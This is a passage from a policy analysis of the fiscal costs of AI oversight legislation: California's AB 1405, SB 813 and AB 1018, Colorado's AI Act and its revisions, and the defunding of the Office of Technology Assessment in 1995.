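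GovOps's estimate of $5–10 million looks high compared with the cost of similar work. At DOJ's rate of $250,000 a position for SB 53, it would pay for 20 to 40 positions. The Office of Emergency Services later asked for $618,000 a year to run SB 53's reporting system. GovOps's estimate was 8 to 16 times that amount, although GovOps would have had additional duties, such as collecting fees and publishing auditors' details.

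In principle, auditors would have paid for the program. AB 1405 let GovOps set enrollment fees at up to the program's reasonable administrative costs. That cap would stop the state from making a profit, but the fee could still be high. If 100 auditors enrolled, each would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year to cover GovOps's estimate, and small firms might not have enrolled. The 2025 text also seems to describe a single fee, due before an auditor's first covered audit, which would make it hard to cover the program's annual costs. The bill went to the Senate's suspense file despite the fees.

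Most of the opposition was about policy rather than the state's costs. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA, a technology trade group, argued that the bill was premature because AI auditing had few accepted standards and few qualified people. The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants, warned that several regulators might end up overseeing the same auditors and that coordinating them would increase the state's costs.

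### Held in 2025, passed in 2026

AB 1405 passed the Assembly on June 2, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1405* (2025), and two Senate policy committees approved it 11–1 and 11–2. It reached the Senate Appropriations Committee on August 18, at the hearing where Caballero warned about future costs. The committee held the bill on August 29, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The committee gave no reason. Cost is a more plausible explanation for AB 1405 than for SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, since AB 1405 had strong support in the policy committees and a large estimated annual cost in a tight budget year.

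The bill stayed on the suspense file for almost a year. In June 2026, Sen. Jerry McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan announced that they would rewrite their bills to work together. McNerney's office explained in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* that SB 813 would produce voluntary safety standards and AB 1405 would register the auditors who checked systems against them. Neither bill would take effect without the other.

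On August 13, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) passed AB 1405 without asking for amendments. As of July 28, LegiScan showed no action on the bill since the committee had held it a year earlier. Unless Bauer-Kahan rewrote the bill in early August, the committee passed the same text it had held, with the same cost estimate.

Support for outside audits had grown in the meantime. The Illinois legislature had passed a bill requiring them, and in June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties. If the cost of AB 1405 hadn't changed, this growing support explains its passage better than cost does.

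The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives GovOps until January 1, 2029 to open the register. At GovOps's own rate, a two-year delay would put off $10–20 million of spending, minus the cost of building the system. Delay is a common way to make a bill easier to afford. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) shows that the committee delayed several other bills that day, including one on eviction data and one on care homes for the elderly.

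Other changes make the 2025 estimate a poor guide to the law's cost:

- Auditors will pay the fee every year.
- A covered audit is now any audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, whether or not a law requires the audit. More auditors will have to register, so GovOps can spread the cost among more of them.
- GovOps may investigate complaints itself and remove auditors from the register. This adds work that the 2025 version left to other agencies.
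- The Board of Accountancy will investigate complaints about licensed accountants, who can meet many of the law's requirements by following their profession's existing rules.

As with SB 1047's fees, GovOps can't spend the money without an appropriation, and it will need other funds to build the register.

### SB 813 begins with the Attorney General

In March 2025 McNerney replaced the contents of SB 813, a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, with a plan for private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). The Attorney General would designate MROs for three years at a time, and they would certify AI models and applications as safe enough.

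Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification. Under the May 2025 text, if someone sued over an injury caused by a certified system, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. An earlier version went further and made certification a defense to liability. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, wanted this kind of protection to attract developers without forcing them to take part.

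The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave no total cost. It described the Attorney General's department's costs of choosing MROs as "potentially significant" and said the new presumption might lead to more lawsuits, or more complicated ones. A day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time, so a few dozen extra days would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Attorney General could have charged the MROs fees to recover the department's costs, but not the courts'. The committee held the bill on May 23, 2025.

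### A commission with an old estimate

McNerney revived the bill on January 5, 2026, without the legal presumption. A new body under GovOps, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, would now choose the private assessors, renamed IVOs. It would also keep a public list of them, compare their standards, advise state agencies that buy AI, and report to the legislature every two years.

These changes removed both costs in the 2025 estimate, because the Attorney General would no longer choose the assessors and certified developers would no longer get special treatment in court. The bill's new cost was the commission.

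The analysis that staff prepared for the Senate floor vote didn't include that cost. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), dated January 23, repeats the May 2025 estimate almost word for word, including the typo "Trail Courts" for trial courts. It covers DOJ's work on designating MROs and the lawsuits that the presumption might encourage, though the bill no longer contained the designations or the presumption. It gives no figure for the commission's members and staff, or for GovOps's work in setting it up.

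The Senate Appropriations Committee had approved the bill 5–2 the day before, and the full Senate passed it 31–7 on January 27. The staff may have run out of time, because the bill had to leave the Senate by the end of the month, but senators still voted with a cost estimate for a different bill.

In June McNerney moved the commission to the new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was due to open on July 1. The commission would have seven members. The Governor would appoint five: two from businesses that develop or use AI, one academic, one from civil society and one to represent workers. The Attorney General and the president of the Board of Accountancy would fill the other two seats or send someone in their place.

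The commission would write a minimum standard for complying with state law and a more demanding standard for safety. Ordinary auditors would check companies against the minimum, and IVOs would apply the higher standard. The June text dropped the commission's power to charge fees, so the state would have needed another source of funding. To avoid paying for two similar bodies, the text provided that an e-Safety Advisory Commission would take over the work if another bill, AB 1709, created one.

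The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven-member commission could know enough to write standards for health care, banking, transportation and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly privacy committee's staff suggested that McNerney either give the commission more staff or have working groups of outside experts draft the standards. Hiring staff would cost the state far more than using volunteer experts. The final law uses working groups and does not create the commission.

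| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the assessors | Power to charge them fees | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Yes | Court presumes a certified developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New commission under GovOps | Yes | None |
| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | No | None |
| As enacted | GovOps | No | An audit is relevant but doesn't settle the case |

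### The commission disappears in August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 813 on its suspense file on August 5 and passed it 11–3 on August 13, with the commission still in the bill. The committee's list of results describes one change to the text, to "remove contingency language", which refers to the clause that made SB 813 depend on AB 1405 becoming law. The committee also sent the bill to the Rules Committee.

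The list includes neither a cost for the commission nor a financial reason for the change, though it does include references to resources for some other bills. For example, the committee cut a section from an electricity bill to reduce the state utilities commission's workload. The committee was also willing to stop new offices that day, since it held a bill on an Office of Food Security and Affordability.

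Amendments removed the commission from the bill eleven days later. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records them as author's amendments, made on August 24 while the bill was in the Rules Committee. The changes were therefore McNerney's, at least formally, and came after both fiscal committees had finished with the bill.

The next day the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, wrote to McNerney about the new text. In its letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the group welcomed the removal of the commission and the standards it would have written, as well as the explicit statement that no developer had to hire an IVO. It still opposed the bill, arguing that the state should rely on international standards and that IVOs might not be competent, but it raised no objections about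 the state's budget.

A dispute over policy fits the evidence better than a concern about cost. Businesses had attacked the commission for months, and the amendments gave them several things they wanted. One of these, a statement that audits are voluntary, saves the state little or nothing. Cost could still have played a part, since moving the work to GovOps probably saved money, and Newsom's office may have told McNerney privately that it wouldn't accept a new commission.

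On August 30 the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate agreed to the amendments. LegiScan's roll call shows a Senate vote of 39–0, though its bill history lists 37–0. Seven senators had voted against the January version.

### What GovOps has to do, and with what money

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives GovOps until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet, and how it will suspend or remove those that fall short. The criteria must cover technical expertise and independence. A company may pay an IVO to assess its system, but the payment can't depend on the result.

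GovOps must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each IVO will send GovOps and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and funding, starting at least 12 months after it is designated.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, credited the idea of independent assessments to the expert panel Newsom appointed. Unlike SB 53, which also grew out of the panel's work, the new law places no duty on AI developers, so they do not have to use IVOs. A developer that gets an audit can use it as evidence in court, but the audit does not decide the case.

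SB 813 gives GovOps no power to charge the organizations that apply for designation. GovOps can't use auditors' registration fees either, because AB 1405 reserves those for running the register. Unless the legislature provides other funding, GovOps will have to do the work with its existing staff. Its rules for designating the best auditors are also due a year before the state's register of ordinary ones.

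Supporters hope that legislators will later require audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step toward a system with more "required or expected audits". OpenAI said it would prefer federal requirements for technical assessments, but called California's laws a step in the right direction. Members of Congress have proposed federal licenses for IVOs.

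### Audits that California legislators dropped

California legislators had already removed audit requirements from several AI bills, including SB 53. The Assembly privacy committee lists three others:

| Bill | Audit duty that was dropped | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Regular independent audits of companion chatbots, with a public summary | Became law in 2025 |
| SB 503 | Independent audits of health care AI under a bill aimed at biased systems, with a public summary | Awaiting an Assembly floor vote in July 2026 |
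| AB 1064 | Regular independent audits of companion chatbots for children | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |

In July 2026, two bills still included audits: AB 1018, on automated decisions, and AB 2023, on companion chatbots. AB 2023 passed the Senate Appropriations Committee on August 13. It would have the Attorney General write professional standards for the auditors, adding a state cost that the earlier chatbot bills mostly avoided.

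The privacy committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to the dropped duties was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and what standards auditors must follow. They did not blame state spending. Their evidence was thin because it came from a letter in which business groups opposed AB 1405, and companies that don't want audits have a reason to complain about the quality of auditors. Still, the staff's explanation is more convincing than cost to the state, because the companies would have paid for the audits.

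State spending may have indirectly affected the debate over AI audits. AB 1405, which would have supplied part of the missing framework for approving auditors, spent a year on the suspense file with a cost estimate of $5–10 million. Meanwhile, opponents could argue against audits because the state had no such framework. In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance made the reverse argument against SB 813, saying California shouldn't set up a system for approving auditors until it had decided which AI systems needed audits.

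### Illinois requires the audits first

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 without waiting for a register of auditors. Its audit requirement covers companies that develop large AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like SB 53, the bill requires them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law.

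The auditor would see whatever company material it needed. Its report would describe any serious departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency could read the full report, while the public would get a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. By July Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it.

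SB 315 does not create a new agency, and developers would pay the auditors. The state's main expense would be the staff who read the reports and act on them. This expense could be substantial, since California's DOJ asked for eight positions to enforce SB 53, which gives it no audits to review. But a good audit could save state lawyers some of the work of finding violations.

The saving depends on the quality of the auditors. Illinois would require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the business groups that opposed AB 1405 argued that AI auditing had hardly any. A developer could look for a lenient auditor, and the Attorney General's staff would need enough technical knowledge to notice.

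## When government must comply with its own AI law: California and Colorado

The bills described so far would have regulated AI developers and auditors, so most of the state's cost would have been the staff needed to supervise them. A law on automated decisions can cost a government far more, even if it creates no new agency, because governments make many of these decisions themselves. A public hospital may use software to judge which patients need extra care, a university to sort applications, and a court to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If the law covers every organization that uses such systems, these bodies must comply too.

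California's AB 1018 and Colorado's SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, applied to public bodies as well as companies. California's fiscal staff estimated that AB 1018 could cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Colorado's fiscal staff asked for no money, but 15 months after signing the law, the governor put its cost to state agencies at nearly $5 million a year.

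### AB 1018's price in August 2025

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1018 in February 2025. The bill would have regulated automated decision systems (ADS), software that produces a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment. It covered "consequential decisions" about matters such as a person's job, housing, education, health care, bail or public benefits. An organization using an ADS for such a decision would have had to notify the person, correct wrong data and offer an appeal. Developers would have had to evaluate their systems every year for accuracy and discriminatory effects, and independent audits would have begun in 2030.

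The July 2025 text expressly covered state and local agencies. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists what the affected bodies expected to spend:

| Body | Estimated cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DOJ | $2.5 million or less | Enforcement |
| Civil Rights Department | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year | Enforcement |
| Labor Commissioner | Possibly millions a year | Enforcement |
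| University of California Health | $42 million once, about $24 million a year | Compliance |
| Health and Human Services Agency | Low millions to low tens of millions a year | Compliance in 12 departments |
| State Controller | $1.4 million a year for two years, then $761,000 | Compliance |
| State Water Board | Likely millions a year | Compliance |
| Judicial Council | Likely hundreds of millions a year | Possible loss of risk assessment tools |
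| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year | Compliance |
| All state agencies using ADS | Possibly hundreds of millions a year | Compliance |

DOJ and the Civil Rights Department would have spent at most $4.7 million a year combined on enforcement. University of California Health, the state university's health system, expected compliance to cost it about five times that each year for audits, administration, training and software changes.

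The largest cost estimates are the least detailed. University of California Health and the Controller gave exact compliance costs, which total about $25 million a year after the start-up period. With the Health and Human Services Agency and the Water Board included, the itemized costs outside the courts are probably still less than $100 million a year. The committee's staff presumably reached "hundreds of millions" by assuming that many other agencies would face similar costs. Counties gave no total, though they could have asked the state to reimburse them.

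The courts' figure depends on a prediction that judges would lose software they use to help decide whom to release before trial. Nonprofits, universities and the state of Virginia built some of these tools, and the analysis predicts that the developers wouldn't bother to meet California's requirements. It doesn't explain how losing the tools would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At the committee's rate of $10,500 for a day in court, $100 million would pay for about 9,500 extra days.

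CalChamber (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, used the estimate to warn senators that the bill would cost four state bodies alone "nearly $80 million". That is close to the sum of University of California Health's one-time cost, one year of its continuing costs, and up to three years of costs at the other three bodies. A senator could easily have mistaken it for an annual cost.

### Whether the bill covered a spreadsheet

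The State Water Board complained that the definition of an ADS was vague and could cover "excel workbooks", which its staff use in many programs. It expected to have to evaluate each covered workbook, notify the people affected and offer them appeals. Otherwise, its staff would have to find ways to analyze data without any tool that met the definition.

The complaint had some basis in the text. The bill excluded calculators, databases and datasets, but a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by a formula does more than store data. But the bill covered only decisions about natural persons in listed areas, so it would not have applied to many of the board's decisions, which concern water suppliers and businesses. Penalties that the board imposes on individuals might have been covered, because the list included penalties assigned by a government body.

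A broad definition raises the estimate because an agency pays for each covered system. Suppose a department has four machine-learning tools and 100 spreadsheets that produce scores, and each covered system costs $50,000 a year to evaluate and administer. The department would pay $200,000 a year if the law covers only the machine-learning tools, and $5.2 million if it also covers the spreadsheets. An agency that builds its own spreadsheets would also count as their developer, so it would be responsible for the yearly evaluations and, from 2030, the audits.

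Agencies disagreed about what the bill covered. The Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation reported that it used no ADS and expected no immediate costs. But it also listed several tools that estimate the risk of reoffending or assess prisoners' needs, including the commercial program COMPAS, and warned of significant costs if the bill applied to them. The courts assumed in their estimate that the bill covered risk assessment tools. The Department of Finance thought that the bill might apply to its trial of generative AI for analyzing legislation.

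### How AB 1018 died

The Senate Appropriations Committee passed AB 1018 by 5–2 on August 29, 2025, despite its estimated cost, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). On the same day, the committee held Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which would have cost $5–10 million a year. Senators may have discounted AB 1018's larger estimate because so much of it was guesswork, or expected later amendments to reduce it.

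Bauer-Kahan amended the bill on September 5, but the courts continued to oppose it, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025). She then postponed it until 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that she wanted more time to talk with Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

The final text, dated August 28, 2026, is posted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy as *AB 1018* (2026). That version excluded spreadsheets by name and covered only systems that use personal information to evaluate someone or predict something about them. The list of consequential decisions no longer included criminal justice, elections or legal services. An agency could give advance notice through a general statement on its website. These changes addressed the Water Board's complaint and probably removed much of the courts' cost, but public agencies still had to comply, including in health care.

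The bill got no further than the Senate floor. Senators moved it to third reading, the stage before a final vote, on August 30, one day before the session was due to end according to CalMatters' *Keep an eye on these 5 deals as California lawmakers close out* (2026). Neither GovBuddy nor FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* lists a Senate vote. Because 2026 was the second year of a two-year session, as Alajaji (2026) notes in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, Bauer-Kahan would have to introduce a new bill to try again.

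The cost to government may have contributed to the bill's failure, but many opponents were businesses worried about their own costs. Legislators did pass SB 947, a narrower bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or fire workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). In mid-September it was awaiting the governor's decision.

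### Colorado leaves the cost to later budgets

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, and most of its requirements were to take effect on February 1, 2026. Developers and users of certain AI systems would have to manage the risk of discrimination, assess the systems' effects, notify people about important decisions and allow appeals. The Attorney General would enforce the law.

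The legislature's nonpartisan staff issued the first estimate, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Note* (2024), in April. It concluded that the Attorney General could handle complaints with existing money, and it didn't discuss what state agencies would spend on their own compliance. In May, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Revised Fiscal Note* (2024) acknowledged those costs but left agencies to request money in later years. Neither version called for an appropriation.

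The Judicial Department disagreed. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), it wanted $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time employees in the first year, mostly for probation services. The department assumed that the law covered any work done by a computer instead of a person. The fiscal staff thought the law defined AI more narrowly and that agencies had plenty of time to check their systems before 2026. They later explained that most state systems followed rules written by human programmers, such as a formula for calculating a benefit, so the law didn't clearly apply to those systems.

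This reasoning weakened as software companies added generative AI to office products that state agencies already used. Agencies also disagreed about which systems the law covered. In 2025 the Judicial Department asked for seven positions because its probation software gives people risk scores. The Joint Budget Committee funded half a position.

### A $783 million deficit

On August 6, 2025, Governor Polis called a special session to begin on August 21. *Special Session Planning* (Executive Committee of the Colorado Legislative Council, 2025) includes his order. He blamed a new federal tax and spending law for a $783 million deficit, and asked legislators to make SB 24-205, the state's AI law, cheaper and consider delaying it. He estimated that SB 24-205 would cost state agencies "near $5 million annually", which is about 0.6 percent of the deficit.

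In Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session*, Representative Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, said she remembered a fiscal note with no appropriation and didn't understand the new figure. A state presentation had given a range of $2.5 million to $5 million. The governor's office replied that the Judicial Department had doubled its estimate to at least $1.4 million, and that the 2024 note wouldn't normally have included money for a law two budget years away.

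The budget gave Polis another argument for a delay he already wanted. In May, two months before the federal law passed, he had asked legislators to postpone SB 24-205 until January 2027, and a bill to revise it, SB 25-318, had failed that same month. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Tests Gov. Jared Polis as Special Session Begins* (2025) described federal funding cuts as the main reason for the session but also reported that technology companies and investors had been arguing that the AI law would raise their costs and hinder innovation.

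### The replacement costs more than the law

Titone and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez responded with SB 25B-004, which would have replaced SB 24-205 with disclosure rules. The August 21 version of Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) put the bill's cost at $4.4 million or more in the first year and at least $7.1 million each year after that. The staff counted this on top of what agencies were already spending on SB 24-205. The bill had a broader definition, and the state's Office of Information Technology expected it to affect at least 19 systems.

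The estimate for probation services shows how the staff reached these figures. They assumed that 71,000 people a year must be told how the software had used their personal details, which would take 7.2 employees. They also assumed that 10 percent of them, or 7,100 people, would challenge the results. At 90 minutes each, the challenges would take 10,650 hours, or the work of six employees. With a little legal and technical help, the Judicial Department would need 14.1 positions and $1.7 million a year, or about $24 for each person affected.

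After an early round of amendments and new information from agencies, Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2025) put the first-year appropriation at $4.78 million. The Senate then cut it by about half, to $2.29 million in new appropriations. The Colorado Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Committee of Reference Report* (2025) added an exemption for probation software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) also let public bodies direct people to the state's existing records-request system instead of setting up a new one.

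Part of that reduction only postponed spending, because the Senate moved the start date from February 1 to May 1, 2026, leaving two months of operation in the budget year instead of five. The probation exemption was more clearly a saving. It eliminated the Judicial Department's $858,264 share and let senators take back $27,786 that the department had already received for SB 24-205.

The legislature eventually removed the new rules and only delayed SB 24-205, from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis signed the delay on August 28, 2025. The final version of Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) recorded no change in spending. The staff assumed that the state's existing budget already covered SB 24-205, so their estimate showed no savings from the delay, even though Polis had asked for changes partly to save money.

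### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2026 Rodriguez proposed another replacement, SB 26-189, most of which would take effect in January 2027. It would require notice when software materially influences an important decision, and an explanation and human review if the result is unfavorable. It covers government services and public benefits but excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis.

The initial note of May 4, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), estimated a one-time cost of about $121,000 for a lawyer to write rules. The revised note two days later, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), halved the estimate of the lawyer's time and put the cost at about $56,000. By May 7 the bill had reached the House Appropriations Committee. A federal court had already ordered the Attorney General not to start enforcing SB 24-205, or any bill amending it, until he finished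 writing rules and the court ruled in a case between the AI company xAI and the state.

| Date | Proposal | Estimated cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| April–August 2024 | SB 24-205 | No appropriation |
| August 6, 2025 | SB 24-205, in the governor's order | Near $5 million a year |
| August 21, 2025 | SB 25B-004 as introduced | At least $4.4 million, then $7.1 million a year |
| August 24, 2025 | SB 25B-004 as amended in the Senate | $2.3 million in new appropriations in the first year |
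| September 2025 | SB 25B-004 as enacted | None |
| May 6, 2026 | SB 26-189 | $56,286 once |

The estimate for SB 26-189 is low because the staff assumed that the 2026–27 budget already included enough to begin carrying out SB 24-205, and that agencies would request more if they needed it. In 2024 the staff had left these costs to future budgets, so neither bill's official estimate included the cost of compliance. As of September 2025, no agency except the Judicial Department had received money specifically for these costs.

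### What an exemption saves, and who loses protection

Some of these costs follow directly from the bills' wording. AB 1018 named state agencies and health care, so University of California Health had good reason to expect high costs, although its figures are hard to check without a count of its systems. The cost of the Water Board's spreadsheets and Colorado's probation software depended more on interpretation. For the probation software, legislators funded half a position, and the Judicial Department had asked for 14 times that. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025) estimated that a clearer definition would save about $65,000 a year by making the half position unnecessary.

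Exempting every public body from AB 1018 would have saved most of the estimated cost. The state would still have paid for enforcement, including up to $4.7 million a year for DOJ and the Civil Rights Department, plus the Labor Commissioner's work and any new lawsuits. Delaying the law for public bodies would have saved less in the long run but given agencies time to list their systems and replace guesses with actual figures.

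The main objection to an exemption is that government systems are the ones people most need protection from. A job applicant can try another employer, but someone on probation can't choose another probation department. Colorado's exemption would have removed the new rights from the 71,000 people a year whose cases made up the Judicial Department's estimate. The estimate included the hours needed to hear their challenges but not the harm a wrong score could do to them.

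There is evidence that such harm can occur. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2016 investigation of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica. The investigation found that Black defendants were 77 percent more likely than white defendants to receive a higher risk score for future violent crime, even after accounting for age, gender, earlier crimes and actual reoffending. California's corrections department said COMPAS is one of the tools it uses, but AB 1018's final text no longer covered criminal justice.

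California's courts argued that pretrial tools reduce bias in detention decisions, so strict rules could hurt defendants if developers withdrew the tools. That depends on how accurate and fair each tool is, which AB 1018's yearly evaluations would have measured. Legislators could also put government systems in a separate bill with its own estimate. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248 (Cabaldon)* (2026) describes a bill that took this approach by setting rules only for state agencies.

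## The Office of Technology Assessment: closed by an appropriations bill

Most of the AI bodies described so far lost their staff, duties or money before they opened, but an office that has worked for decades can also lose its funding. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised it on technology, by ending the office's funding in the yearly bill that pays for Congress. OTA regulated nobody, but like most AI oversight bodies it needed expensive experts and a new appropriation every year. The law that created it is still in force, and some members of Congress want to fund it again to advise them on AI.

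### What the office did for Congress

Congress created OTA in 1972, when many members felt they depended too heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. In that year's debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that agency experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, when a committee asked for a study, OTA's staff and contractors consulted experts and interest groups, then wrote a report that set out policy options without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 documents, from full assessments to background papers, on subjects such as energy, health care and national security.

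A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies and appointed its director. Ten outside experts sat on an advisory council with the heads of two other agencies that serve Congress, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) and the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a study, so most members of Congress could not order one themselves.

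OTA's budget in its last full year was about $22 million. Congress capped its staff at 143 employees, but contractors brought the total to around 200, so accounts of its size differ.

### The votes of 1995

Republicans took control of both houses of Congress in January 1995 and, according to SpaceRef, looked for unnecessary spending first in Congress's own operations. The House Appropriations Committee left OTA out of H.R. 1854, the legislative branch appropriations bill for fiscal year 1996. The committee wrote in its report that CRS or GAO could take over any work worth keeping.

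| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 21 | House vote to change a rescue amendment, giving OTA $15 million and moving it into CRS | Passed 228–201 |
| June 21 | House vote to add the changed amendment to the bill | Failed 213–214 |
| June 22 | House repeats the second vote | Passed 220–204 |
| July 20 | Senate vote to set aside its own rescue amendment | Passed 54–45 |
| July 27 | House and Senate negotiators settle the final bill | OTA to close |

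Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that wrote the bill, had proposed the House rescue. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered the cheaper version, which would have cut OTA's budget by about a third and eliminated 50 of its 190 jobs. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a report from the American Institute of Physics, describes the uproar when this version lost by one vote. Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the House passed the amendment the next day. (The Congressional Research Service says at one point that the amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate report confirming that the House adopted it.)

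The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the House plan, arguing that a merger would harm CRS because the two agencies worked so differently. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, then tried to save OTA with a floor amendment. Senators tabled the amendment, which killed it without a direct vote on its merits, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), in the newsletter of COSSA, a social science association.

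Negotiators from the two houses had to choose between giving OTA $15 million and closing it. Negotiators often compromise in such cases, but Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, had already promised to "fight to shut it down in conference", whatever the House had voted. The negotiators agreed to close OTA. Members could then only accept or reject the whole bill, so saving OTA would have meant voting down the budget for all of Congress.

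OTA closed on September 29, 1995, as Houghton had told the House the day before (*In Memoriam*, 1995). President Clinton vetoed H.R. 1854, but he objected that Congress was funding itself before finishing the other spending bills. An identical bill later became law and gave OTA $3.6 million for an "orderly closure". The office's funding ended in February 1996.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act. OTA's board, duties and powers are still in the US Code, so an appropriation might be enough to reopen it, although Congress would have to appoint a board and the board would have to hire a director. But the closure law mentions the office's "abolition", and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might want to state that the 1972 act still applies. Congress has reopened an office this way before. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their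 procedures, also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

### How much the closure saved

Packard told the House that the bill would help balance the budget and show Americans that Congress could "downsize". Vote Smart's *Appropriations Bill FY96, Legislative Branch* lists the bill's total as $2.17 billion, so OTA's $22 million was about 1 percent of it. After closing costs, Congress saved about $18.4 million in the first year. That was only $11.4 million more than Houghton's plan would have saved that year, or half a percent of the bill.

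The House could have funded OTA's entire budget and stayed within its spending limit. Fazio pointed out that the bill was $26 million under the limit before anyone tried to restore the office. Packard could have argued for cutting something anyway, because Congress doesn't have to spend up to the limit and would never cut anything if it spared every program that cost 1 percent. That argument doesn't explain why Congress chose OTA. House members who want to revive the office credit one of its studies, on computers at the Social Security Administration, with saving more than $350 million, about 16 years of OTA's final budget.

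The wish to set an example better explains the closure, because voters notice a closed agency more easily than a slight trim to every account. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote at the time that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to downsize.

Packard praised OTA's work, but his main argument for closing it was that it duplicated what CRS and GAO could do. The two agencies covered many of the same subjects but were poorly equipped to replace OTA. CRS mostly answered questions in hours, days or weeks. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican member of OTA's board, told the Senate that only 4 percent of GAO's staff had PhDs, few of them in science or engineering, while 58 percent of OTA's staff had doctorates.

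Critics also said OTA was too slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House Science Committee, later complained that they often arrived after Congress had made its decision. This was a real weakness, but not every proposed replacement was faster. The House committee had suggested using the National Academies, whose studies took 18 months on average, plus six to nine months to arrange a contract.

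Critics had accused OTA of bias since its early years. In a 1980 book quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the reporter Donald Lambro complained that many of its studies matched the views of Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat. In 1984, an OTA paper cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile defense shield. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, though three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended the paper. Morgan told Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*, that such work was part of the reason the office got into trouble. Not all Republicans were hostile, since a Republican-controlled House voted to keep a smaller OTA.

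*Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that OTA closed because too few members had ever used it. The rules on who could start a study support this view. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so no House Republican had ever chaired a committee with the power to request one. The new majority had to decide whether to fund OTA when most of its members had never been able to request a study.

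### Attempts to restore the money

The Congressional Research Service lists the attempts to revive OTA up to 2020. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) gives two of the vote counts.

| Year | Proposal | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill to authorize funding | $20 million a year | No vote |
| 2003 | Bill to authorize funding | $20 million a year | No vote |
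| 2004 | Amendment for a similar center inside GAO | $30 million | House rejected it |
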